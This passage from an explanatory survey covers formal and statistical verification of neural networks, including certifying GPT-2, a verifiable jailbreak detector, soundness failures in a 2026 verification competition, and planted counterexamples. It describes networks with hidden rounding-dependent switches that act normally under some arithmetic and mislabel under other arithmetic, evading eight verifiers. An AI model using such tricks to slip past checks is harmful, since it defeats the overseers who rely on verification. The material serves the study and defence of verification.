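2. Run it on m further random inputs and measure how far each output lies outside the hull.
3. Sort these m distances and enlarge the hull by the ℓ-th smallest.

With m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, the formula gives 99.7% confidence that the enlarged region contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of the permitted inputs, weighted by their probability of being sampled. The confidence is below 100% because the sample drawn in step 2 may be unrepresentative. A pixel counts as robust if its original label scores highest everywhere in the region.

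An earlier version trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and used NNV to compute the small network's possible outputs. That calculation ran out of time or memory when many pixels could change. The newer version needs no second network and handles changes to the whole image, measured in any of the usual norms.

The guarantee doesn't cover inputs chosen by an adversary. If one in a million permitted inputs is a counterexample, the 8,000 random inputs would include no counterexamples 99.2% of the time, and the statement about 99.9% of inputs would still be true.

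The scoring that Ladner and colleagues describe doesn't separate probabilistic answers from proofs. NNV and n2v both have a conformal mode, which gives probabilistic answers, so their 2026 competition totals may include some results that aren't proofs.

### Splitting the proof

Compositional verification divides a system into parts and proves something about each. Under its basic rule, called assume-guarantee reasoning, one proof shows that the second part behaves correctly if its inputs satisfy some assumption, and another shows that the first part's outputs always satisfy that assumption. Splitting a network this way saves memory because the verifier handles only one part at a time.

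*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. For example, suppose a verifier splits the small network with b = 2.5 after the hidden layer and assumes that h1 and h2 are each at most 2. The first part satisfies this assumption, but the second part can then give A a score of 4, so the proof fails. The first part also satisfies the assumption that h1 + h2 is at most 2, which guarantees a margin of at least 0.5. But a verifier can't express this assumption if it describes the values passed between the parts only by a separate range for each.

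The rule works better where a network connects to the rest of a machine, because engineers can often specify what they need from the network. For the braking car described earlier, the assumption could be that the network commands braking of at least 5 metres per second squared when the car is moving at 20 metres per second and an obstacle is 40 metres ahead. A neural network verifier checks the assumption, and a separate proof about motion shows that the car stops in time.

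*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) builds on a language called Vehicle, in which an engineer writes the condition on the network once. Vehicle translates it into a training loss, a query for the verifier Marabou, and code for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof about the car doesn't involve the network's weights, but Marabou still has to analyze them, so separating the two tasks doesn't make a large network any easier to check.

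### Language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into an embedding. Verifiers usually let every number in these embeddings vary by up to ε.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this to the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and 12 Transformer blocks. The inputs were eight tokens long, and the property was that the model's first choice for the next token stays the same. Their method has two parts, because GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens and bounding every logit closely would take too long:

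- For the 20 tokens with the highest logits, it approximates the whole model by a linear function around the original input and adds an allowance for the error.
- For the remaining tokens, it estimates how far the model's last internal vector can move and derives a looser bound on each logit.

The table gives the results for 50 inputs at each radius. Each check took about 22 seconds.

| ε | Certified | Withstood attack |
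|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

At the largest radius, the first part of the method succeeded for 90% of inputs, but the looser bounds on the other 50,237 tokens lowered the overall success rate to 40%.

Both allowances for error come from random samples, although Zhang and colleagues describe all their certificates as sound. The method measures the error at no more than a few dozen altered inputs and multiplies the result by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified two cases in which an attack then found a counterexample. After Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, their attacks broke no certificate. This is evidence from testing, and a stronger attack could still break one. They also derived a bound on the linear approximation's error that needs no sampling, but on a four-layer toy model it was at least 75 times as large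 as the sampled figure, which is probably too large to certify much.

The perturbation set is also tiny. According to Zhang and colleagues, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The set therefore contains no text other than the original, so the certificate doesn't cover any edit a user could make. Adding or deleting a word falls even further outside the set, because it changes the number of tokens and shifts all those after it.

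Models in use are far larger than this GPT-2. Kimi K2, an open model that the company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many, and accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' results for a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters suggest that certification quickly becomes harder as models grow. The researchers checked only which token receives the most attention from an attention head in the second layer. They certified 41.1% of cases, while 90.9% withstood attack, and each input took about 45 minutes.

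Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from edits that people make. They take the synonyms of each word, enclose their embeddings in a convex hull, and combine the hulls for all words. The resulting set covers every combination of synonyms, but verifiers can't yet carry it through a whole model. They propose to verify one block at a time:

1. Choose a box of possible inputs for each block. For the first block, it must contain all the synonym combinations.
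2. Compute an enclosure of the block's outputs.
3. Check that this enclosure fits inside the next block's input box.

If every enclosure fits inside its box, the separate proofs combine into a proof for the whole model. So far they don't fit. For one layer of GPT-2, the box Ladner and Althoff could handle was about five times too small. They suggest using more computation to calculate the bounds, enlarging the boxes, or retraining blocks to be more robust.

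Researchers who study how language models work often replace part of a layer with a simpler network whose units are easier to interpret. For single layers, Ladner and Althoff proved bounds on how far the replacement's output can differ from the original's, including in a model with one billion parameters. The proofs apply to sets of layer inputs built from sample sentences, so they don't cover every input that the earlier layers could produce.

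Better verifiers alone wouldn't be enough, because GPT-2 often isn't robust to synonyms. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and no verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases. Some of the changes may be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

Another option is to verify a smaller model that guards the large one. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety rules. The detector reads tokens one by one and updates an internal state with a linear formula, so the exact range of its output is easy to compute. At each token, the formula multiplies the existing uncertainty by a fixed factor and adds some more. With a factor of 0.9, the total never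 exceeds 10 times what one token adds, but with a factor of 1.1 it would reach about 138,000 times that amount after 100 tokens. The design keeps the factor small enough to prevent such growth. The certificate covers only the detector, and its radius is again a distance between embeddings, so it doesn't directly show which edits to the text are covered.

### Testing at that scale

Attacks still work on language models of any size, and each failure they find comes with the prompt that caused it, which developers can use to fix the model.

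A test that finds no failures can support a statistical claim. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use cause no failures, the failure rate for such prompts is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. A network that receives 100 million such prompts a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day.

Such a calculation does not apply to an attacker, who picks prompts because they are unusual. There are about 10^94 ways to add 20 tokens to a GPT-2 prompt, so a search that tries a billion of them covers almost none. A failed attack, like failed restarts of PGD, therefore puts no upper limit on the number of failing prompts.

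*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers from 2023 to 2025 on attacks on language models and more than 200 on defences. It adds that new attack techniques come out more often than updates to defences, so a test result can soon be out of date.

### Will proofs reach advanced AI systems?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to show that the systems are safe, as builders of critical infrastructure already must. Safety guarantees would rest on a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The paper argues that research could make this approach feasible and that the resulting systems could compete with systems without guarantees.

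Some researchers who work with current tools are also hopeful. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* states that verifiers so far handle only small networks, but predicts that progress in bounding methods will make individual properties provable for models with billions of parameters. Ladner and Althoff believe that tighter bounds and retraining can close the gaps between their blocks. In their experiments, training with verification in mind cut the proven difference between a layer's output and its replacement by about 90%.

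Better tools are less able to resolve doubts about the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that a proof is only about symbols, and that applying it to the physical world requires models and measurements far more detailed than anyone can expect to have soon. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* is optimistic about scale, but notes that nobody has yet found an adequate mathematical description of tokens and changes in meaning.

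Text also lacks a distance within which the correct answer stays the same, which is what makes a norm ball a usable specification for images. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a set defined by the number of edits includes texts that should get a different answer. It also leaves out many that should get the same answer, because a sentence can be completely reworded without changing its meaning.

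The evidence so far gives more reason to hope for verification of narrow properties than of general safety. Verifiers can already check conditions like the braking rule on small networks, and they may become able to do so on larger ones. Nobody has written comparable input and output conditions for a rule such as "do not help anyone build a weapon", and even a faster verifier would need them.

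## When a test or a proof is wrong

An adversarial test can miss failures, for example because of gradient masking, but anyone can check a failure it reports by running the network on that input. A "proven" verdict usually can't be checked so directly, because the verifier doesn't output the reasoning behind it.

Better software may never remove this difference entirely. A counterexample is a short proof that a property is violated, but a property that holds may not always have a similarly short proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that if there were a way to write such proofs for all properties that hold, NP would equal coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem.

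In practice, a false "proven" verdict is usually discovered only if someone finds a counterexample. False counterexamples are much easier to catch. In the 2026 verification competition, Agate received 955 penalties, more than five times as many as all the other tools together. Its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that processed its counterexamples. Agate received 661 penalties on the safeNLP benchmark, which has 662 violations, so its search had probably found real failures that the bug then corrupted. The organisers could detect the invalid counterexamples by running the networks.

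### Credit for unproved answers

SobolBox, the sampling tool whose "proven" answers are unsound by its developer's own account, shows how this affects the scoring.

On LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing controller, SobolBox returned "proven" 59 times, found one violation and received full marks. SobolBox had not proved the 59 results, but they are almost certainly right because eight other tools reported the same totals.

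SobolBox did worse on cGAN, where a network generates a picture of a vehicle at a given distance and then estimates that distance from the picture. It answered all 21 instances and received credit for nine "proven" answers and ten violations, but two penalties reduced its score to zero. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each found 12 violations, so SobolBox had probably answered "proven" on the two instances for which it was penalized. No other verifier proved more than eight instances, so at least one of SobolBox's nine credited "proven" answers may also be wrong, though nobody produced a counterexample.

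SobolBox received credit for 204 "proven" answers, 203 of them on networks with two to five inputs, where samples can cover the permitted region fairly densely. With 10 points for a right answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, guessing "proven" gains points on average if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. The threshold is lower if the other tools are likely to miss the counterexample.

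### ACT's 200 transformer proofs

ACT reported all 200 properties in the vision-transformer benchmark as proven, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, and no tool found a violation in the rest. A false "proven" answer would therefore have gone unnoticed. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

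In 2023, Marabou reported "proven" for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

ACT's other results don't suggest an unusually strong verifier. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark it proved 35 instances, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it received ten penalties on two other benchmarks. But its developers built in a check that can expose unsound bounds by comparing them with sampled runs of the network. All 200 images may well be robust, and ACT may have a method that suits transformers. The competition's rules offer no way to confirm or refute the result, which lowered α,β-CROWN's score for this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

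### Planted counterexamples

Running a verifier on networks with known counterexamples is a more direct test. Zhou and colleagues train small networks to contain counterexamples that attacks rarely find:

1. They generate random inputs with random labels. For half of them, they pick a random point near a corner of the L-infinity ball, where every input value changes by at least 98% of ε.
2. They train the network to give a wrong label at that point, but only by a narrow lead. The loss stops increasing the lead at 0.01, because a bigger lead makes the point easier to find.
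3. At the same time, they train the network to withstand PGD in the rest of the ball. They reuse attack results from the last 300 rounds of training, since training on new ones alone often undoes earlier progress.
4. They discard every planted counterexample in a ball where AutoAttack, or PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, finds a failure.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In one network with ε = 0.5, the counterexamples were on average 0.00026 away from an input the network classifies correctly.

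The benchmark exposed a bug that affected two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Both reported "proven" for networks with planted counterexamples and average pooling, a layer that averages the values in a small moving window. Both tools used the same library, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou reported "proven" for 19 of 20 planted counterexamples in transformers, and the exact cause is still unknown.

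The 2026 competition used a version with 60 instances on two new networks, some of which really are robust. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Proven | Violated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN found the most violations, probably because branch and bound led it to regions that an attack would miss. Its developers also designed the benchmark, which may have helped. Its single penalty was enough to put vibecheck first. NeuralSAT's eight penalties may not all be false proofs, because the organisers count missing counterexamples and wrong verdicts together.

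### Rounding errors

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about the network in use, because computers round numbers. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits. After 2^24, which is 16,777,216, the next number it can represent is 16,777,218, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. The result of 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 therefore depends on the order of the additions:

- From left to right, 1 + 1 is 2. Adding 2^24 gives 16,777,218, and subtracting 2^24 leaves 2.
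- Starting from 2^24, adding 1 changes nothing, and neither does adding 1 again. Subtracting 2^24 leaves 0.

Carefully written verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up to account for rounding in their own calculations. But the left-to-right calculation involves no rounding, so a verifier that uses this order computes exactly 2 for both bounds. A computer that adds in the other order gets 0, which is outside those bounds.

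Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) conclude in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers may not hold for the deployed network. The order of additions in a deployed network can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

Two earlier attacks, both from 2021, exploited rounding in other ways. Zombori and colleagues designed a network that causes numerical errors in a verifier's MILP solver. Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the network.

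Szász and colleagues used sums like the one above as hidden switches in a digit classifier. Depending on the result of the sum, the network either works normally or gives wrong labels. One such network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, had 0.11% accuracy when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks. All eight detected the easiest of three switches that depend on the order of additions, but none detected the hardest one or the switch that depends on precision. The hardest switch produced no wrong labels in the eight environments they tested, so the failure that the verifiers missed there was possible but not observed in those tests.

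These attacks require someone to tamper with the network. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when the smallest margin is close to zero. If the deployed network always uses the same precision and order of additions, a verifier can reproduce them exactly, and its bounds then hold for that network. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst order, a problem Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

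### Borderline counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Suppose the small network from earlier sections has b = 2.00005. The logit of A never exceeds 2 on the square, so the network is robust by a margin of 0.00005. The input (1.0001, 0) lies just outside the square and gives A a logit of 2.0002, which is above b.

Earlier competitions accepted small violations of the constraints, which in effect changed the problem. One tool could receive credit for the input (1.0001, 0) as a counterexample while another received credit for a correct proof. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraint exactly, so (1.0001, 0) no longer counts. The organisers also recompute the output with a fixed version of the software.

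The input (1, 0) would still earn points, because it misses the failure condition by less than the permitted 0.0001, a difference that rounding could explain. The fixed software makes the decision repeatable, but it also rounds, so it can't determine the exact output.

### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up built with Claude Code, received no penalties. Its developers call it "vibe-coded" and mostly used Claude Opus 4.8. They had two months, which left little time to find subtle errors.

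The lack of penalties is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that vibecheck's proofs are correct than it may seem. The organisers can only penalise a false "proven" answer if another tool finds a counterexample. Other tools found a violation that vibecheck missed in only about 22 regular-track instances, and vibecheck correctly gave no verdict on these. For most of its 1,947 "proven" answers, the main evidence is that other verifiers agreed.

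The same is true of verifiers written by people, but AI agents can produce complex verifiers faster than experts can review them. It would help to be able to check each proof regardless of who wrote the verifier or how.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can output its reasoning as a certificate, which a separate program checks. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, users then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

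The branch-and-bound proof for the small network with b = 2.5 ended in three cases. A short certificate lists them together with the multipliers that keep A below 2.5:

- With the first ReLU inactive, A is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 gives A ≤ 2.
- With only the second ReLU inactive, A = x1 + x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives A ≤ 2.
- With both active, A = 2·x1. Doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives A ≤ 2.

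Finding the cases and multipliers may take a long search, but the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that the sums are right. Marabou can produce such certificates. If a rounding error causes a false "proven" verdict, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

Certificates for larger networks also contain many intermediate bounds and can become extremely large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that producing these certificates takes a lot of memory and forces the verifier to switch off some optimisations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary parts of proofs. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%.

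*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes a more compact proof format that works with several verifiers. It records only the cases, each as a list of active and inactive ReLUs, and leaves out the multipliers. A proof for the small network would need three entries. The checker uses the commercial solver Gurobi to confirm that no case contains a counterexample.

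Their checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. However, the user also has to trust Gurobi, and Marabou's developers suspect that Marabou's errors on the planted counterexamples came from how it interacts with Gurobi. Using several solvers would reduce the risk.

Duong and colleagues tested the format on 400 problems, with networks of up to 1.7 million parameters. NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 cases and α,β-CROWN's averaged 230, though NeuralSAT's cases were harder to check. The checker confirmed 93.7% of one verifier's proofs and 99.4% of the other's. On 54 problems that Marabou had solved, the slowest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

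A checker can contain bugs too, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one for Marabou's certificates in a language that also let them prove the checker correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025).

Even a correct certificate applies only to an ideal network that computes in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out the rounding problems that Szász and colleagues found. The competition's organisers want to require certificates for "proven" verdicts in the long term. The checker by Duong and colleagues currently supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so it couldn't check ACT's 200 transformer proofs.
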